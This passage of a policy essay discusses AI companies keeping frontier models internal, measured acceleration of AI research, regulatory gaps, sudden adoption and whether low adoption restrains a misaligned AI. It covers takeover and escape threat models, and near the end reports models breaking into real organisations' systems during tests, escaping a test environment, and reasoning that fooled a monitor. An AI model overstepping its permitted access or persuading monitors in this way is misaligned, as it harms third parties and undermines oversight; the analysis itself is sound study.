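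A company could in theory refuse to release a system capable of taking over. Lifland doubts that this would work, because such a system would probably be better than people at most things and far better at some. It might appear safe, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful, and the system could escape or somebody could steal it. A system might also take over from inside the company without being released, although Lifland thinks this would require more capability.

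This suggests that a check at release could come too late. But a company could check its models both before internal use and before release, so this does not show that delaying release is harmful. The case against delay also depends on what people outside the company lose from it.

### What outsiders miss

In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI improve at its fastest, while the public uses models that are months behind. Lifland thinks this contributes to the lack of an effective response. A large gap between internal and public models also concentrates power and keeps outsiders from using the best models for safety research.

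Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of the scenario, made a similar case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He expects the leaders of a company that builds artificial general intelligence to keep it secret for some months while using it to build stronger systems. They would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and rivals racing to catch up. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

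Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, in which some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and concluded that the test was safe. He expects equally serious arguments about AI, but with fewer calculations to settle them.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make matters worse by intensifying the race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out even if the American public doesn't. The Soviet Union, for example, learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

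Co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how much access outsiders need. Kokotajlo proposes telling the public what the best internal systems can do and giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, while keeping the weights secret. Lifland thinks a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one. Kokotajlo's plan would probably be enough for alignment research, since he expects it to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. It would do less for public awareness, because most people would still read about the models rather than use them.

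### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives an idea of how much outsiders miss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

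The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

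People who looked only at public models could easily have missed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results of the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. That explanation no longer fits the data once the internal models are added to the chart.

The doubling also implies a much larger increase in the amount of research work done, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her calculation, AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If the extra speed comes only from algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple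 model that gives the two equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on about ten times, but stresses that the figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve times. If ten is right, a fifteen-week delay gives a company that keeps using its model nearly three years' worth of research labour, but not three years' worth of experiments.

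The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern if the race itself is dangerous, but the redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

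Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

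Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI doubles progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

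### How long models stay private

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview sooner than that, six weeks after staff began using it, but the wait for a public release falls within his range.

The withholding ended on 9 June with the release of Fable 5. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview itself to the general public, which is probably why Lifland still counted it as withheld in July.

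Fable 5 became unavailable within three weeks of its release, when the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the two configurations of one model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The government also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Lifland thinks the controls on Fable may have delayed its internal use as well, but not the development of later models.

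*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Sottiaux said his team had become so much more productive that it moved some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression of his own company's product, but it fits with the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic.

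In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects developers to keep their best models private for longer. He argues that preparing a release slows down the race to build the next model, because a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and teach the model skills its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs. Even if the delay stayed the same, it would matter more than it used to, because models now improve faster.

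Developers still have commercial reasons to release models, and Anthropic has found a way to release them without offering every capability to everyone. In September it again released one version to the public and another to vetted users, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Most customers therefore get the new model without a further wait.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people in the debate want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

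### What a delay protects

Fewer people can misuse a dangerous model if the developer keeps it from the public. The developer knows its employees and can watch what they do, but it knows much less about millions of customers. Safeguards help, but a determined user may keep rewording a request until one version gets through. Even one such success could be disastrous if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

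A delay can also give defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did for software.

Lifland thinks the biggest drawback of releasing a model may be that rivals use it for their own AI research. They can have it do the research or train their own models on its answers (distillation). Either way, dangerous systems arrive sooner and the leading company's lead shrinks. Sottiaux's account suggests the boost to rivals' research could be large. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which would reduce this problem without delaying the release.

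A lead makes the world safer only if the company uses it to be careful. A company that is six months ahead could spend three months on testing and still be first. If it spends all six building the next model, delaying release protects its lead without giving anyone more time to prepare.

Internal use may also help a company find out whether a model is aligned before the public depends on it. Anthropic's staff discovered some of Mythos Preview's worst behaviour that way. Lifland accepts this point but would rather companies first try a new model in settings less risky than AI research.

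These protections depend on the company keeping the model secure. Delaney and Acharya cite a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in 2025. A stolen model carries the misuse risk of a public release without the safeguards. An internal model is also more worth stealing the further it is ahead of the public ones.

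Patel rejects the idea that a model can be too dangerous for the public but safe enough to build its successor. He compares it to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training.

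This argument is convincing when the danger is misalignment, because a model that deceives customers may deceive its developer too, but it is less convincing when the danger is misuse. A model that follows every instruction would be dangerous in a terrorist's hands but could be fairly safe with a careful researcher. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what people could do with it, so its decision was less inconsistent than the comparison suggests. But a company that doubts its control over a model has much less reason to think internal use is safe, and Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

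### Lifland's verdict

Lifland thinks delaying public release of the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes people safer from misuse over a period of weeks or months. He finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, because a public release also teaches people about the risks and lets many more defenders use the model.

He thinks delay is probably harmful in the long term, though he is not certain. Future superintelligent systems may invent the worst weapons. Protection against these weapons would depend less on particular defences prepared today than on how well society had handled AI in general.

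Whether delay is safer may also depend on the type of weapon. Lifland thinks attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. But a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much, whereas attackers and defenders make similar requests when they look for software flaws. Refusals could therefore replace some of the delay for biology, but in cybersecurity they also take a useful tool away from the people repairing software.

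He considers a more disciplined strategy, in which companies always keep their public models well behind the stronger ones they give defenders. This might be the best protection against misuse for several years, but it would be expensive. If a company later released a much stronger model all at once, society would also be less prepared than if it had seen each step.

Lifland guesses that public release is better given most people's beliefs and values, unless they care almost entirely about misuse in the next few weeks or months. He tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But a model that poses much less risk than that can still help criminals shut down hospitals, and that alone gave Anthropic reason to delay a release.

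His argument about successors is strongest for models that can do most AI research themselves. He would prefer companies to release such a model publicly before using it to build the next one. He also allows that delaying releases could be a useful political step towards delaying internal use, but he wants people who support it for that reason to say so.

### Rules that begin at release

Lawmakers wrote many AI laws assuming that a company develops a product and then sells it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare the EU's AI Act, two state laws and a proposed federal law, and find that each could let internal use escape scrutiny.

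| Law | What release triggers | What applies to internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Detailed reports on the model | The Act probably covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use", but regulators mainly get a general description of its safety procedures |
| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
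| New York's RAISE Act | A public transparency report | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and a register of large developers |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | A ban on release if the developer has not complied | A duty to supply code, data and weights on request, but no enforcement while the model stays inside the company |

The two state laws also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that a model running thousands of research tasks is still in testing. Kwon and Casper find nothing in either law that settles the question.

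Internal models can also change faster than companies are required to report on them. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company doesn't have to report any of the changes separately if it judges each one too small to matter. The quarterly summary comes later and need not include the underlying test results.

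Regulators may also not know what to ask for, because an internal model doesn't generate the complaints, news stories and independent tests that a public one does. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know the model existed. New York's register identifies companies but not their internal models. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, so regulators could learn about a failure without having seen what led up to it.

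Existing laws may apply to internal use of AI models more often than companies assume. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts from the US and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a company could dispute the broader reading, and regulators would have to be willing to defend it.

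Lifland worries that rules like these make releasing a model more burdensome while hardly affecting internal use. He has the same concern about proposals to make developers liable for the harm their models cause, since a model used only inside the company is less likely to harm anyone directly. The state laws partly address his concern about internal use because they require reports on it. But the public doesn't see those reports, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to check them. METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private data only because the company agreed to give it access.

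## What could bring unused capability into wide use suddenly?

Use of a released model can stay low for years and then rise within weeks. This can happen even while models improve smoothly, because adoption is often a yes-or-no decision that depends on what others have decided. An accountancy firm may wait until its competitors use AI, its insurer covers AI's mistakes and job applicants know the tools. If many firms are waiting for one another, a small event can set off widespread adoption.

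### How one firm can hold back a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter analyses decisions of this kind by giving each member of a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before that member does. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the model to the spread of innovations.

Suppose each of 100 firms will adopt AI once a certain number of the others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The firm with threshold 0 adopts first, then the firm with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have adopted. If the firm with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, adoption would stop after the first firm, because no firm would be willing to be second. An observer would probably conclude that the first group loved AI and the second distrusted it, even though the groups differ only in one firm's threshold.

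In the second group, a discount for one firm could restart adoption. If one of the two firms with threshold 2 takes the discount, the other follows, and so do the remaining 97. Steady progress in AI could have the same effect. Suppose better models gradually lower every threshold above zero by the same amount. No more firms adopt while the two lowest of these thresholds fall from 2 towards 1. When they reach 1, both firms adopt and the rest follow.

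Such a cascade can still be slow. In the first example one firm adopts per round, so if each firm needs three months to see how the last one got on, the whole process takes 25 years. The speed depends on how many firms have similar thresholds. If r(t) is the share of firms that have adopted by round t, and F(r) is the share with thresholds of r or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, adoption stops at about four firms. With 13, a few more firms are willing to adopt early, and the formula gives about 16 adopters after eight rounds and 94 after eleven. Someone who watched the first eight rounds would have little reason to expect the jump in adoption over the next three.

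Real firms don't follow fixed thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to small differences between groups, and so easier to predict. One firm that adopts early by chance can bring the number of adopters up to the next firm's threshold, which lets the cascade continue. The threshold model explains how a sudden jump in adoption could happen, but nobody can use it to predict one without knowing real firms' thresholds.

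### Easier and cheaper products

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most of what its model could do had been available for months in similar models, through a less convenient service for programmers. The model came from a series that had finished training early that year. OpenAI trained it to hold a conversation, which also improved it, and put it on a free web page. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

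A fall in price can make existing capabilities affordable to more people. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a thinking model that people could use free in an app or download and run themselves. DeepSeek charged software companies $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US. On 31 January OpenAI gave its free users a thinking model for the first time.

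Yet hardly any free users selected it before GPT-5 introduced automatic selection that August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users using a thinking model on a given day then rose from under 1% to 7%. The change in the default setting increased their use more than free access had.

A company with a large audience can also get a new product to many people quickly. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can browse the web, send emails and book travel. Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). They used it mostly for shopping, and spent so much that Meta asked the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits.

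Meta's Muse app was not an instant success, even though many people already had Meta accounts. Muse is a separate app, although people can also use it through WhatsApp. InternetUA's *Застосунок Meta Muse посів друге місце в App Store США* (2026) reports about 83,000 US iPhone downloads in Muse's first days, compared with 4.3 million US downloads of Meta's social network Threads on its launch day. Meta then promoted Muse heavily, and by one estimate in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), the app received 39% of the company's advertising spending in the first part of October.

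Most people who tried Muse did not become regular users. A quarter of those who set it up use it every day, according to Meta, and EconoTimes reports a seven-day retention rate of 30%. Just over three million people gave it at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. But even occasional use of an agent can have consequences that occasional chatbot use doesn't, because the agent can spend money and send messages.

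### When checking stops being worthwhile

A small improvement in reliability can greatly increase use if it lets people stop checking the results. Let p be the chance that a result is wrong, L the extra cost of a mistake that nobody catches, and c the cost of checking. If a check always catches mistakes, it is worthwhile only when:

p × L > c

Suppose it takes a programmer ten minutes to check a piece of code, and a missed mistake wastes five hours. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, skipping the check loses 15 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. At a 3% error rate, the average loss falls to nine minutes, and skipping the check saves time. A programmer who checks everything can accept at most 48 pieces of code in an eight-hour day, even if the model writes them instantly, but that limit disappears once the programmer stops checking.

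Some programmers seem to have reached this point for much of their work in late 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he did about 80% of his programming by hand or with autocomplete in November, but left about 80% to agents in December. He is one unusually skilled user, but a change like his can be explained without a comparable leap in capability.

People can also stop checking too soon, because the worst mistakes may be too rare for them to have seen. Suppose one result in 10,000 contains a mistake that wastes 1,000 hours. That adds six minutes to the average time lost by skipping a check, enough to make checking worthwhile again at the 3% error rate. But a programmer who has used the model 300 times has only about a 3% chance of having seen such a mistake, and would probably think it safe to stop.

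### Recessions

Firms may put off reorganising until a recession, when they have fewer sales to lose from the disruption and may be cutting staff anyway. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that the vast majority of the decline in US middle-skill employment happened during recessions. Many middle-skill jobs, such as clerical and factory work, consist of routine tasks that machines can take over.

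Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for direct evidence that firms had changed how they worked. They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare US metropolitan areas that the Great Recession of 2007–09 hit hard with those it hit less hard. In the hard-hit areas, the share of advertisements asking for education and experience rose by about 5 percentage points (16%) relative to the other areas. The share asking for cognitive and computer skills rose by 2 to 3 points (8% to 12%).

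Most of the difference remained in 2015, when the local job markets had largely recovered, and it held after Hershbein and Kahn allowed for the supply of skilled workers. This makes it less likely that employers had become choosier only because more skilled people were looking for work. Firms in the hard-hit areas also bought more personal computers, and the firms that raised their requirements were more likely to have invested. Computers were an old technology by then, so this is good evidence that a recession can bring existing capability into use.

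Hershbein and Kahn's study is weaker evidence that this happens suddenly. They had no job advertisements from 2008 or 2009, so they could not date the change precisely, and advertisements show what employers wanted rather than whom they hired. The change could have taken two or three years, which is still fast for workers. Hershbein and Kahn point out in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* that a gradual change would leave far fewer people needing to retrain at once.

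### Emergencies and changes in the law

Doctors could already see patients by video in 2019, but Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, generally paid for this only if the patient lived in a rural area and went to a clinic to take the call. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the government suspended those rules and let doctors use ordinary apps such as FaceTime. Remote Medicare visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department.

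The emergency and the change in the law happened together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Patients had a strong reason to stay at home, but many doctors could not have afforded to see them by video without pay. The work also changed little, because the same doctor talked to the same patient for about as long as before. A system that replaced the doctor would have required new rules about responsibility and a way to check its decisions.

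Legal permission alone may have a limited effect. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets Doctronic's AI system renew some prescriptions, but doctors had to review its early decisions. Lifting a restriction works faster when people have already built their work around a product. For example, access to Fable 5 began to return the day after the US government ended export controls on it. Ending a pause in AI development would differ from both cases because it could bring new capabilities as well as wider use of existing models.

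### War

Palantir's Maven Smart System is software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps US military staff select targets. The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After a month, the total was 13,000.

Use of Maven spread further during the war. In March the Pentagon planned to give it permanent status and long-term funding, according to a memo seen by Reuters (iGuRu.gr, *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ*, 2026). By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). It had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, a Pentagon official said (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it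 to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

The war can't explain all of this growth. A May 2024 contract had already provided for thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The war probably sped up an expansion the Pentagon had been preparing for years, and that preparation may be why the military could use Maven so heavily on the first day.

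On that day, a US strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Maven's role is in dispute. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven listed it among recommended targets, and that some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

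Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). As of late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the error began in the records, and people had less time to notice it because the software sped up the rest of the work. Similar errors happen without AI. Investigators blamed human error after the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

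### Light use and deeper change

These cases support the claim that access to AI can spread suddenly, but give less support to the claim that whole organisations can change as fast. ChatGPT, DeepSeek's app and Muse each gained millions of users within weeks, mostly for light use. Nearly two years after ChatGPT's launch, US workers used generative AI in only a small share of their working hours. Coding agents changed the way many programmers work, but Narayanan found that software teams were releasing products only moderately faster. Organisations changed more deeply during the Great Recession, but this probably took years. The US military also changed more deeply, after years of preparation.

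The fastest changes happened when one decision could remove a barrier for many people. OpenAI changed a default setting for all of ChatGPT's users, the US government changed the payment rules for all Medicare patients, and commanders can order their staff to use a system. None of these decisions required thousands of independent organisations to wait for one another, the way Granovetter's firms do. Project Glasswing's repairs, by contrast, depend on hundreds of separate projects.

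After a trigger, organisations still have to connect AI to their existing software and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Meta is working with the retailer Walmart and the software company Shopify on a standard that would let customers' agents deal securely with a shop's agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be "uneven", according to Osmonbekov, because some businesses don't want to give up direct contact with their customers. Somebody also has to decide whether the customer, the shop or Meta pays if an agent orders the wrong thing. Most triggers don't remove the need for such procedures, which are among the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

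Computing capacity also limits how quickly use can grow. DeepSeek was so short of servers after R1's success that it stopped selling credit to software developers for almost three weeks in February 2025. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Meta plans to build enough capacity for Muse to serve more than a billion people, but this will take several years. Meta also hopes to make Muse more than ten times as efficient, which would let the same capacity support far more use. An agent that works for hours needs far more computing power than a chatbot that answers a question, so deep use is likely to reach the limit sooner than light use.

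### Does waiting make the jump larger?

When more capability is unused, each new user gains more, but the number of new users doesn't necessarily rise. At the current pace of progress, a trigger that suddenly brought an organisation up to date would raise the time horizon of the models it uses about tenfold if the organisation had been one year behind, and about a hundredfold if it had been two years behind. The value of its work would rise by much less, since many of its tasks are short or need a person anyway.

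The number of new users depends more on the barrier than on how capable the technology is. Better video calls would not have added much to the 52.7 million remote visits in 2020, because that total depended on how many patients needed a doctor and how many of them could skip a physical examination. More capability can attract more people if it gives them a new reason to adopt the technology. ChatGPT would probably have attracted fewer people if OpenAI had built it on GPT-3, its 2020 model.

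Unused AI capability doesn't come with idle chips to run it, so the comparison with the older hardware overhang is misleading. In that case the unused stock was computers, and a new algorithm could run on all of them at once. A company that leaves a model unused for a year can't save that year's computing time to run it later. Developers could move chips from research to customers, which would let use rise quickly for a while, but a jump in heavy use across the whole economy would need more data centres. Waiting therefore makes a jump more valuable, but makes it broader only if the extra capability persuades more people to adopt AI or the supply of computing power has grown in the meantime.

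### When is a jump dangerous?

Sudden adoption is dangerous when harm spreads faster than people can find and correct it. Suppose an AI tool for hospitals has a fault that takes three months to find. If ten hospitals adopt the tool each month, about 30 will have it by then, compared with 1,000 if that many adopt it in the first month. More users can help find a fault sooner, as they did when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. But they can't help much when the harm takes time to appear, for example if the tool misses slow-growing cancers.

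It also matters whether people can reverse the harm. A company that replaces its customer service with a bad chatbot loses mainly money, and it can hire people again. Many layoffs at once would be a severe economic shock, but governments could still support workers while they retrained. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, and it is very hard to undo the theft of millions of people's medical records. The Muse jump is therefore more worrying than its light use suggests, because a fault in one agent, or an attack that worked on it, might also affect millions of others with access to email and payments.

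Some triggers weaken the checks that would otherwise limit the damage. Governments suspend rules in an emergency, firms cut staff in a recession, and armies at war want to act before the enemy does. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military staff have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

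After the Minab strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes might have prevented the strike, and none obviously required a better model than the military had in February. Because adoption before the war was slow, the Pentagon had had almost two years to introduce them.

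## Does low use of AI in the economy restrain a misaligned AI?

To do lasting harm, a misaligned AI would need some mix of permissions, money, machines and human help. If banks, factories and armies have given AI systems little of this, a misaligned one has few means of doing such harm. Slow adoption might therefore protect people from a misaligned AI as well as from an employer's careless use of an aligned one.

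### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor base this argument on a distinction between capability and power. In their original essay, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A model may be capable of running a power station but have no way to open a valve in one. It gains that ability when somebody connects it to the controls, and that person can decide how much the connection allows. Computer security has a principle for this called least privilege, which is to give each program only the access its job requires. For example, a company might let an accounting agent read every invoice but not pay any.

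The newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough. It treats this claim as largely separate from the argument about slow economic change, and says a reader could accept one and doubt the other. Its case for safety therefore requires people to keep setting limits as adoption grows, but doesn't require adoption to stay low.

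People who worry about an AI takeover often include power in their definition of capability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts a system as having advanced capability if it beats the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish argues that the disagreement is mainly about the step from capability to power, which only one side takes for granted.

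Both sides are partly right. How far low adoption restrains an AI depends on which route to power it takes, because the tasks on that list have different requirements. An AI that excels at engineering can't build much without equipment, but one that excels at persuasion needs only someone to talk to.

### Would an AI destroy what it depends on?

AI systems run on chips and electricity, and people make the chips and maintain the power stations. An AI that killed those people would soon stop running. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra discusses when this would stop being true. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its own power supply, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips and build the robots that do all this. Today's systems are very far from being able to do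 so.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20.

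Part of their disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general system could work out the rest by trial and error.

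Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar view of dependence by asking what an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that it would have to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get human help while hiding its actions, and be able to carry on without people. It would have to keep working after society had collapsed because a catastrophe would leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer's team concluded that causing extinction would be extremely hard for an AI, but couldn't rule it out.

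An AI's dependence on people protects much less against takeover than against extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for physical work, and human rulers have always relied on farmers and soldiers. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in its reply to RAND that an AI that had permanently escaped human control would have no reason to hurry, and could keep people alive until it had replaced them.

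The number of people an AI needs also matters. Governing tens of millions of unwilling workers would take something like a state. Cotra worries about the point at which thousands or hundreds would be enough, because an AI might then be able to rely on a small group of people it had coerced or won over. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low soon, because the work is spread around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile has one job that robots can't do, someone has to be there to do it.

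Slow adoption in the wider economy may not keep AI dependent on people for long. Cotra expects AI developers and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, because they face little regulation and like new technology. Mines and power companies might take longer. But an AI could stop needing people to produce its chips and electricity while most offices still used AI only for simple tasks such as drafting emails.

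### Research inside one company

Lifland fears that a misaligned model could shape its successors inside the company that built it, and low adoption elsewhere would not prevent this. But low adoption would leave the model with little influence over anything except other models. A post on the blog Cold Takes argues that AIs of roughly human ability could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. A developer can run many copies of a model in its data centre however little customers use it. Resources would be harder for the AIs to get, because people outside the data centre would have to hand over most of them or fail to stop the AIs from taking them.

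If a flawed model passes its aims to a successor, slow adoption delays the harm without removing its cause. Suppose this happened in 2027 and companies took until 2032 to trust the successor with important work. Researchers would have five years to find the flaw. If they didn't find it, companies would connect the flawed successor to their systems.

### Computer networks

An AI can also reach systems whose owners never agreed to use it. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions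 on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident of its own. An outside company had built all four tests. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

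Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after replaying parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 continued when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had been reckless about harm. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

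None of this required the affected organisations to adopt AI. Their computers only had to be on the internet, as almost every organisation's are. Lack of money didn't restrain Mythos 5 much either. When it couldn't find a way to pay for one service it needed, it found a free alternative.

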